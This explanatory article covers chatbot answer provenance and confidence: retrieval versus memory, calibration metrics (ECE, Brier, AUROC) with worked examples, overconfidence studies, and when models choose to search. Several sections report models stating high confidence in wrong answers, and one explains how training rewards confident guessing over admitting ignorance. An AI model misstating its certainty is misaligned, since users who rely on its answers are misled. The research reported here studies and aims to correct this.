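# Does a Confident AI Answer Come from a Web Search or from Training, and How Can a User Tell?

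## Where can an answer come from, and what does it mean for a model to be confident?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model that people use through a chat window. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The weights stay fixed while people use the chatbot. The model's *parametric memory* is what it can produce from the weights alone, without looking anything up. The model also uses the text it is given when it answers, called the *context*: the conversation so far, any uploaded files, and any web pages that a search has just fetched. *Retrieval* means fetching documents from the web or a database and adding them to the context before the model answers.

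An answer may come from parametric memory, from the context, or from a blend of the two. The source that produced a given claim is the claim's *provenance*. A sentence can look the same and sound equally confident whatever its provenance, and a user may reasonably wonder whether a confident tone means that the model has looked the matter up.

### One question, answered twice

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, uses the question of when Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, was born as an example. The same question is an equally good example for an answer without a search.

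When a chatbot answers without a web search, the model receives the question, together with any standing instructions from the chatbot's operator, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next one. After "Claude Shannon was born on", the token "April" gets a high probability because training on sentences about Shannon adjusted the model's weights in that direction. This process produces the date without retrieving a source page.

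When the search tool is on, the model may first output a search request instead of an answer. In the manual's example, the model outputs text announcing a search, then the query "claude shannon birth date" in a format that Anthropic's servers recognise. The servers run the search and add the results, here the Wikipedia article on Shannon, to the model's context. With text from the article now in its context, the model writes "Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan". The sentence comes with a link to the article and an excerpt of at most 150 characters.

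The model mostly determines whether a search happens. Anthropic lists recent news, current prices and facts that may have changed as reasons to search, and established facts as cases for answering directly. Shannon's 1916 birth date is an established fact, so an ordinary user who asks about it could well get the answer from the model's memory. OpenAI also lets the model choose in its main interface for developers, though an older interface searches before every reply. Google documents a similar sequence for Gemini, using the question of who won the 2024 European football championship. The model determines that a search is needed, sends the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and writes two sentences. Each link is tied to a recorded range of characters in the answer, so one site is cited for the sentence about Spain's win and another for the sentence about its record fourth title.

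Search results may be reduced before they enter the model's context. OpenAI lets developers set how much of the results to include, and in newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model writes a small program to filter them first. The links under an answer may also omit pages that shaped it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of every URL the model consulted, and it is often longer than the list of citations. Search results also stay in the conversation, and Anthropic bills them as input again in later turns. The model can therefore answer a follow-up question from a page it fetched earlier, without a new search.

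### The same process writes both answers

The model has no separate mode for reading. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of an answer as a product over its tokens:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid c) = P(w_1 \mid c) \times P(w_2 \mid c, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid c, w_1, \ldots, w_{T-1})$$

Here $c$ is the context, and $w_1$ to $w_T$ are the $T$ tokens of the answer. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the context and the tokens before it. When the model answers from memory, $c$ holds the question and the operator's instructions. After a search, $c$ also holds text from Wikipedia. The rest of the formula stays the same, and the same weights compute the probabilities, so what the model learned in training still influences the answer.

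The two sources can therefore mix inside one sentence. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) traces which earlier words each new token depends on. It separates content words ("15 minute" and "preheated oven" in a sentence about scones) from linking words ("the", "which"). The linking words depend on what the model has just written in the same sentence, while the content words also depend on text much further back.

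Anthropic's own example includes a detail whose source is unclear. The excerpt attached to the Shannon sentence gives his dates of birth and death and a list of his professions, then breaks off without mentioning Petoskey. The town may appear later in the article, or the model may have supplied it from training, and the sentence would read the same either way. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes earlier work on models' internals which found that knowledge from the weights and knowledge from the context travel through largely separate circuits and persist side by side, so it is unsurprising that an answer can blend the two.

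Knowing that an answer is true also doesn't tell a user where it came from. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives a simple example. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the document in its context supports that answer or is irrelevant.

### Three things called confidence

People who call a model confident may mean that it assigns high probability to its words, states high confidence, or writes in a confident tone.

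Suppose, with invented numbers, that the date of Shannon's birth takes three tokens, with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The formula above gives the date a probability of 0.68, their product. Longer answers tend to have smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, here the cube root, which gives 0.88. Neither figure is the chance that the date is right, because token probabilities are estimates about tokens, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues note in *CALIBER* (2026), and correctness depends on the answer as a whole. For example, a model may split its probability between "April 30, 1916" and "30 April 1916", which are the same date. Chatbot users do not normally see these numbers.

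*Stated confidence* is how sure the model says it is, as a figure ("90%") or a phrase ("fairly confident"). The model writes it token by token like any other text, and it need not match the underlying probabilities or the model's other behavior. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small open models of the Qwen2.5 family in several formats. In one format, the model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In another, it could answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer, losing two for a wrong one and scoring zero for a pass, so answering would score better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but passed on 26.8% of those questions.

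Tone is harder to assess. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strengtheners, such as "I am sure that", from hedges, such as "might". A bare statement ("Shannon was born on April 30, 1916") contains neither and still sounds sure. Wording is also a poor guide to probability. In the studies of human speakers and listeners that the paper reviews, "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. People hedge to be polite and use strengtheners to persuade, and models learned their phrasing from text that people wrote.

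### Scoring confidence against accuracy

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. The score can be a token probability or a confidence figure the model states. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

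Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four of those right. It states 60% confidence on the other five and gets three right.

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

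$B_m$ is a group of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Accuracy is 0.8 in the 90% group, a gap of 0.1, and 0.6 in the 60% group, which leaves no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. An ECE of 0 would be perfect, and 0.05 looks good.

The *Brier score* skips the grouping and takes the squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

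$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01, and a wrong one gets 0.81. At 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The penalties for the ten answers add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.05, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.205. Lower is better. The best of 15 frontier models tested in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) scored 0.103 on that benchmark's questions. The score rewards a model for stating its confidence honestly. If an answer's true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$.

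*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a forbidding name and a simple meaning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half:

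$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the confidence of the right answer and $s^-$ that of the wrong one. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The four right answers at 90% beat the two wrong ones at 60%, which gives 8 wins. The three right answers at 60% lose to the wrong one at 90%. The other 10 pairs are ties. That comes to (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. By its ECE this model is well calibrated, yet its confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong.

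Other confidence figures on the same ten answers pull the measures further apart:

| Confidence stated on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (four right), 60% on five (three right) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 90% on the seven right, 60% on the three wrong | 0.25 | 0.115 | 1 |

A model that states 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, an example that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also use. Its user learns how accurate the model is on questions of this sort but can't use the stated confidence to find the three mistakes. The model in the last row has by far the worst ECE because the answers it gives at 60% are all wrong. A user would still want this model, since the 60% shows which answers to check.

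The Brier score registers both properties, because it splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is like the calibration gap, but it squares the difference between stated confidence and accuracy in each group. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). The model that always states 70% has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so it scores 0.21. For the model in the last row, reliability adds 0.115 to the score and resolution subtracts 0.21.

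Ghosh and colleagues tested models on 842 questions and compared their stated confidence with the agreement among ten answers sampled from the same model. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The models were right on only 28% of the questions, and their stated confidence, once calibrated, clustered near that figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in training. Rewarding a model for calibration lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC, because the model only shifted its replies among a few confidence values it used often.

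ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. If all ten answers in the last row go into a single group, average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE drops from 0.25 to 0.11 although no answer has changed. A published ECE therefore means little unless the grouping is reported too. It should also come with an AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because that is what a user most needs to know when judging a single answer.

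### True, supported, or produced by the source

All of these scores compare confidence with truth, so even a perfect AUROC would not show where an answer came from. When a model states that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, there are three separate things to check: whether the date is right, which depends on the facts of Shannon's life; whether the Wikipedia article supports it, which depends on the article's text; and whether the article produced the model's sentence, which depends on what happened in the model.

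*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a workable test of whether a source supports a claim. A claim passes if a hearer would agree to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the claim. In one of the paper's examples, a paragraph gives George Harrison's birth date in February 1943 and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. It supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though the reader has to work out his age from the dates. The test deliberately does not check truth, so if the paragraph gave the wrong birth year, a claim worked out from that year would still pass.

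*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a claim, from contributive sources, which influenced the model to make it. The contributive sources they had in mind were training documents. Brink and colleagues apply the idea to whether a model uses parametric memory or context.

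Almost any combination of answers to the three questions is possible. If the Wikipedia article misprinted the year as 1961 and the model copied it, the article would have produced the claim and would support it, but the claim would be false. If the model wrote the correct date from its weights and then attached the article, the claim would be true and the article would support it, but the article would have had no part in producing it. A link to a page that supports the claim is a *supporting citation*. It is also a *faithful citation* only if the page influenced the claim, and a reader can't tell that from the page alone.

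Where an answer comes from can matter a great deal to whoever runs the chatbot. Brink and colleagues begin with the case in which Air Canada was held responsible after its chatbot told a customer that bereavement fares could be claimed within 90 days, a rule that did not exist. If the airline had known where such answers came from, it could have checked them against its official policy. But they also find that a model can draw on the intended source and still get the answer wrong.

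Claims are hardest to trace when the model could have produced them from either its context or its training, such as the answer "Paris" when a supporting document is in the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested existing methods for tracing a model's output on cases where the context overlaps with what the model learned in training. Every method performed near chance at telling the two sources apart.

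## When a model answers from memory, does its certainty track accuracy?

With search off and no documents in its context, a chatbot has to answer from what it learned in training, so researchers can compare its confidence with its accuracy without having to work out where the answer came from. In these tests, certainty tracks accuracy only loosely. The best recent models usually give lower confidence ratings to the answers they get wrong. Many others are overconfident, especially on obscure facts, and some small models give almost the same high rating to every answer.

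### High accuracy can hide overconfidence

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on questions from five standard test sets. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all from the winter of 2024–25. The researchers told them not to use the internet and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The models often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong.

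Mei and colleagues nevertheless describe such models as well calibrated when they retrieve knowledge, based on two older multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where all four models got over 90% of the questions right. That is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that always states 95% confidence would have an ECE of 0.03 on a test where it gets 92% right and 0.57 on a test where it gets 38% right. The four models came close to this pattern, with higher ECE on the test sets where they were less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four.

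The fifth test set, SimpleQA, is a better test of memory. It contains short factual questions with no options to choose from, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. All four models got less than 40% right and were poorly calibrated. SimpleQA probably makes models look worse than they would on everyday questions, because it includes only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once. Shannon's birth date is much easier to recall than the winner of a specialist award, but a model may sound equally sure of both.

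More reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. For one SimpleQA question, a model had to name the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. It reasoned from what it recalled of the two men's careers and answered 1961, with a stated confidence of 75%. The correct year is 1969. When Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh session and told it to look for flaws, the confidence fell to 20%. Such reviews improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

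Mei and colleagues also varied how long o3-mini and Claude reasoned before they answered. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose. A model can work out the answer to a physics problem by reasoning, but not the name of a prizewinner it never learned. For recall questions like that, the extra steps seem mainly to make a guess look better founded.

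### Large models, small models and round numbers

The newer models in ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, differ widely. A model that guesses among four options and honestly states 25% confidence gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, scored 0.367. In nearly all its replies it stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on questions that asked it to recall a word, such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter book. Claude Opus 4.6, at the other end of the ranking, was underconfident in every category. Only a quarter of ConfidenceBench tests recall, so its overall scores reflect arithmetic and spatial reasoning as much as memory.

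Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested a still smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, on 1,000 trivia questions. It stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% of them right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than a coin toss. The same model's token probabilities did better. When it spread its probability thinly over many possible first tokens, it was more likely to be wrong, and this signal had an AUROC of 0.701. Gemma's weights therefore hold some information about which answers are doubtful, and its stated figures pass on very little of it. (How a model arrives at the figure it states is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

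Even when models vary their confidence ratings, they use few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Rescaling confidence*, found that more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Users therefore have little reason to read much into the difference between 90% and 95%.

### What current models do when they don't know

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. It gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

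Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and gave no full answer to the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has lower accuracy but a higher net score, 54. Artificial Analysis reports that when Carbon fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one only 11% of the time. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and mostly declined the rest. A user can therefore trust Carbon's answers more than Fable's, since about 93% of the answers Carbon gave were right, against 76% of Fable's. Gemini 4 Argon is more cautious still, giving a wrong answer only 4% of the time when it fails to give the right one.

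Models have improved quickly on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, Claude 4.1 Opus led, and even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the real gain is larger than the change in scores.

Developers also publish their own figures, which need careful reading. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's published hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI later revised the metric again. The company described the changes as fixes that gave its best estimate of performance. Small differences between such rates can result from how they are measured,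 and readers can learn little about memory from a rate unless the developer also states whether search was on.

Models that recall facts better can still be overconfident on harder tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model estimated its chance of resolving each one before trying. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Its estimates had a Brier score of 0.351 (lower is better), while stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. Forecasting success in research mathematics is very different from recalling a date, but the model was one of the strongest of 2026.

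### Does confidence pick out the wrong answers?

If a model's confidence ratings are generally too high or too low, the error is easy to correct. For example, if the answers it rates at 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, a user can learn to read 95% as 70%. This adjustment can't show which answers are wrong, so several researchers have tried to measure separately how well a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

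Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, did so for four open models with seven to nine billion weights, using token probabilities from 224,000 answers. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when the model's confidence is unknown, and $I$ is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. A value of 0 means that confidence gives no information about correctness. On trivia questions, the values ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3, which was not trained to follow instructions. Gemma 2 was the most accurate of the four models, at 63%, and base Llama 3 was the least accurate, at 48%.

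A user can't infer how useful a model's confidence is from its accuracy, or the reverse. An earlier version of the paper reported that the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact opposite of their ranking by usefulness of confidence. Cacioli withdrew that result after finding that the automatic grader had missed many right answers inside longer sentences, more often for some models than for others. With corrected grades, a second set of questions showed no relation between the two. In all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology.

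A confidence rating can also separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well without reflecting any information about the model's own abilities, because anyone can guess that an obscure award is harder to recall than a capital city. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) gave 20 leading models the questions from six benchmarks and asked for a yes or no on whether they could answer each one. In one benchmark, they had removed the Wikipedia passages that contained the answers, so the models would have to answer from memory.

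On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard. They differed mainly in how readily they said yes, and Google's Gemini models were the most consistent in saying it too readily. Moran and Whiting then looked at cases where one model said yes and another said no. If a model's yes reflected its own strengths, the model that said yes should have done better on those items. It did only slightly better, and that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for some models being better overall. They write that Claude's judgments are "just as likely to describe Gemini's actual performance as its own".

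The finding concerns yes-or-no judgments, most of which the models gave before trying the question, and a rating given after an answer may be more informative. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) is somewhat more favorable. In its experiments, the models' behavior and token probabilities pointed to an internal signal of confidence, though it was coarse and depended on context. Both results can be true if much of that signal reflects how hard a question is for language models in general. A model's confidence would then warn users fairly well about hard questions, but poorly about gaps specific to the model they are using.

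### The result depends on how researchers measure

Gemma's token probabilities were a better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that such comparisons can favor either measure for the same answers.

This happens because the probability of each token in an answer depends on all the text before it, including the researcher's instructions. Kim and Kang asked five open models for a guess and a probability on questions from each of four data sets. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and computed the answer's token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer, and 0.15 after a bare question with no request for a confidence rating.

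With the bare question, the average gap in ECE between the two kinds of confidence was 0.304. Changing the context moved the gap by 0.287, nearly as much as the gap itself. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the kind of confidence with the better ECE switched. There were also 8 reversals in AUROC, so the context changed which answers ranked as more certain, not just the overall level of confidence. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instructions, and it also appeared in models with up to 72 billion weights.

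The grading rule also affects the comparison between the two kinds of confidence. When Kim and Kang accepted only answers that matched the reference word for word, accuracy fell by about 11 points. With the bare question, this stricter rule moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in favor of token probabilities, but with the original prompt it moved the gap by only 0.005. A finding that one kind of confidence is better calibrated than the other therefore holds for a particular prompt and grading rule. The overconfidence of stated figures is more consistent. Under the default grading, average stated confidence exceeded accuracy in all 15 combinations that Kim and Kang used to compare grading rules.

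The study also gave the model an answer and asked how likely it was to be right, as users often do. The model's confidence in right answers was only 5.6 percentage points higher than in plausible wrong answers to the same questions. The two answers got the same rating in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher rating in 22%. Choosing the higher-rated answer in each pair, and guessing when they tied, would pick the right answer 55% of the time.

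The wording of an answer affected the models' confidence more than whether the answer was correct. When Kim and Kang replaced one correct form of an answer with the standard form, such as the usual version of a name, confidence rose by 11 points. On questions a model had got wrong, it rated its own answer about as highly as the right one. These were open models of modest size that did not reason before rating, and a leading chatbot may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" to check a fact.

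### Half-remembered and outdated facts

Overconfidence also depends on the kind of knowledge behind an answer. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compared models that answered from supplied evidence with models weakened in several ways, such as being made smaller, having part of their memory degraded or having their reasoning cut short. Partial or stale memory produced much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed sharply in overconfidence, depending on where their competence came from.

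This qualifies Mei and colleagues' finding that overconfidence grew as accuracy fell. Two models may get the same share of questions wrong, yet one may have low confidence when it lacks the information, while the other has high confidence in something it has only partly learned. A plausible explanation for high confidence in outdated facts is that the training text repeated them many times. A model trained on thousands of pages naming a company's former chief executive will give that name a high probability, and its weights may contain nothing that marks the name as out of date.

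A confident answer from memory therefore deserves the least trust when the fact may have changed since training, or when the training data probably included only fragments of it. A search can also help most in these cases. The next section compares confidence with and without a search.

### Why training can reward a confident guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) traces much of the problem to how developers train and grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better however small $p$ is, even for a stranger's birthday at 1 in 365. A developer who selects models by these scores will favor the ones that guess.

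The calculation changes once a wrong answer costs something. With a penalty of $\lambda$ points, the average return on a guess is

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The penalty of one point in AA-Omniscience makes guessing worthwhile only above a 50% chance. The two-point penalty that Ghosh and colleagues set for the Qwen models raises the threshold to two thirds. Kalai and colleagues propose that test makers write the threshold into the question and set the penalty to match, so that a model knows when an admission of ignorance is the better reply.

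This argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not fully why it then states 95%, since an ordinary test gives a right answer the same point with or without a hedge. Mei and colleagues point to another part of training, in which developers adjust a model to produce replies that people rate highly. Unlike the Brier score, these ratings do not reward a model for stating its true chance of being right. GPT-4 was better calibrated before this stage of training than after it.

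### Training for honest uncertainty

Better incentives help to some extent, as we would expect if the incentives are at fault. Cacioli retrained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched how often it was right. The model answered each training question ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The first attempt used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the targets were high, and the retrained model still stated near-maximum confidence.

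The second attempt included the questions the model got wrong, and the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774. In practice, the model learned to state either 5% or 95% confidence. These ratings were crude but useful, since its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% confidence and 22% of the time at 5%. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli added the second attempt after seeing the first one fail, so the result needs repeating.

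Other researchers study whether a model's stated confidence is *faithful*, meaning that it matches how settled the model is on an answer, whether or not the answer is true. They usually estimate how settled a model is by sampling several answers. If it gives 1961 in six out of ten samples, it should state about 60% confidence in 1961 to be faithful. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work finding that leading models largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully, although suitable prompts and training help.

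Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models towards this target. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several replies to the same question, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. Here the model attached a confidence to each sentence, and part of the score depended on how closely those figures matched the agreement among its samples. The model also had to predict how faithful its own figures were. From that prediction Liu and colleagues computed

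$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

where $F_{\text{actual}}$ is the share of sentences whose stated confidence was close to the level of agreement. A model that predicts 0.9 when the true share is 0.5 gets a $Z$ of 0.84. For replies that were more faithful than average, the training multiplied the reward for faithfulness by $1 + Z$, so a faithful reply counted for more when the model also judged its faithfulness correctly.

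Liu and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 questions from a single data set and tested it on ten data sets. In the table, faithfulness ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score uses agreement among samples as the measure of confidence.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
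| Llama, with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, with a special prompt | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a special prompt | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Both small models ended up more faithful than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have far more knowledge. Without the metacognitive feedback, Qwen3 did not become more faithful. The gains carried over to subjects that the training questions did not cover, including mathematics.

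However, faithfulness does not guarantee accuracy. The most faithful version of Llama had a worse Brier score than the version with ordinary reinforcement learning. If a model has learned a wrong date so firmly that it gives the same one in every sample, it would be perfectly faithful if it stated 100% confidence in that date.

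## Does a confident answer mean that the model searched the web?

A confident answer does not mean that the model searched the web. A model is less likely to search for a fact it knows well, so many of its most confident answers come from memory. But search can also raise confidence. In several experiments, models with search results in their context stated higher confidence, even in wrong answers. Confidence could therefore be a sign of either memory or search. Which effect is larger probably varies with the chatbot and the question, and no published measurement suggests that either is large enough for a user to infer where a particular answer came from.

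### Models often skip the search when they know the answer

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions. Each model could use its maker's search tool but didn't have to. Half of the questions were about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half came from news stories of November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training data ended. One of these questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

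GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions but on only 1% of the familiar ones. Both models answered at least 99% of the familiar questions correctly with search turned off, so searching could hardly have improved their accuracy. A user who asked either model such a question would almost always get a correct answer without a search.

The wording of a question also affects the decision. When a news question contained a hint about time, such as "2025" or "recent", the two models searched on 98% to 99% of occasions. Without a hint, they searched on 77% to 82%. A question about a recent event that doesn't sound recent is therefore more likely to get an answer from memory. Doubt does not always lead to a search either. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, and on most of the others it chose the option "not enough information" without using the tool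 that could have supplied the information. (The researchers' records of searches were unreliable for the other two models.)

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, a study revised in August 2026, used harder questions about older facts. The 783 questions asked, for example, who had led an organization in a given year, and the models' training data covered the period in question. Kale tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, once with search off and once with up to two searches allowed. Each model was most accurate on the questions it chose not to search for:

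| Model | No search | One search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 85.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.3% | 85.7% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | 84.3% | 52.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 35.1% |

The models' tendency to search on harder questions explains this pattern better than Kale's suggestion that unnecessary searches can do harm. Haiku was less accurate after a search because it mostly skipped the search on questions it could already answer. It searched on 681 of the 783 questions, and it got only 36% of those 681 right with search off, compared with 74% with search on. The searches corrected 295 wrong answers and spoiled 33 right ones.

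Both studies tested GPT-5-mini. It searched on 1% of the familiar questions and, by Kale's counts, on about 78% of the older facts, only half of which it could answer from memory. A model's confidence in its memory seems to be a fair guide to when a search would help. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) tested whether confidence in an answer given without documents predicts whether a retrieved passage will improve the result. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74, above the 0.5 expected by chance. The same confidence barely predicted whether five passages would help more than one.

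### Sometimes the model should have searched

Kale also wrote 288 questions about recent facts, such as who currently runs a given company, whose answers had changed since the models' training data ended. The four models answered between 6% (Sonnet) and 12.5% (GPT-5-mini) of these questions without searching, and all 103 of those answers were wrong. The design made this almost certain, since a model that relied on its memory would give the old answer.

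The idea that a confident answer must have been looked up would mislead a user most in these cases. Kale asked for confidence ratings only on the older facts, so the study can't show how sure the models were of their outdated answers. The previous section described evidence that models are especially overconfident when their memory is stale, so these models probably didn't hedge.

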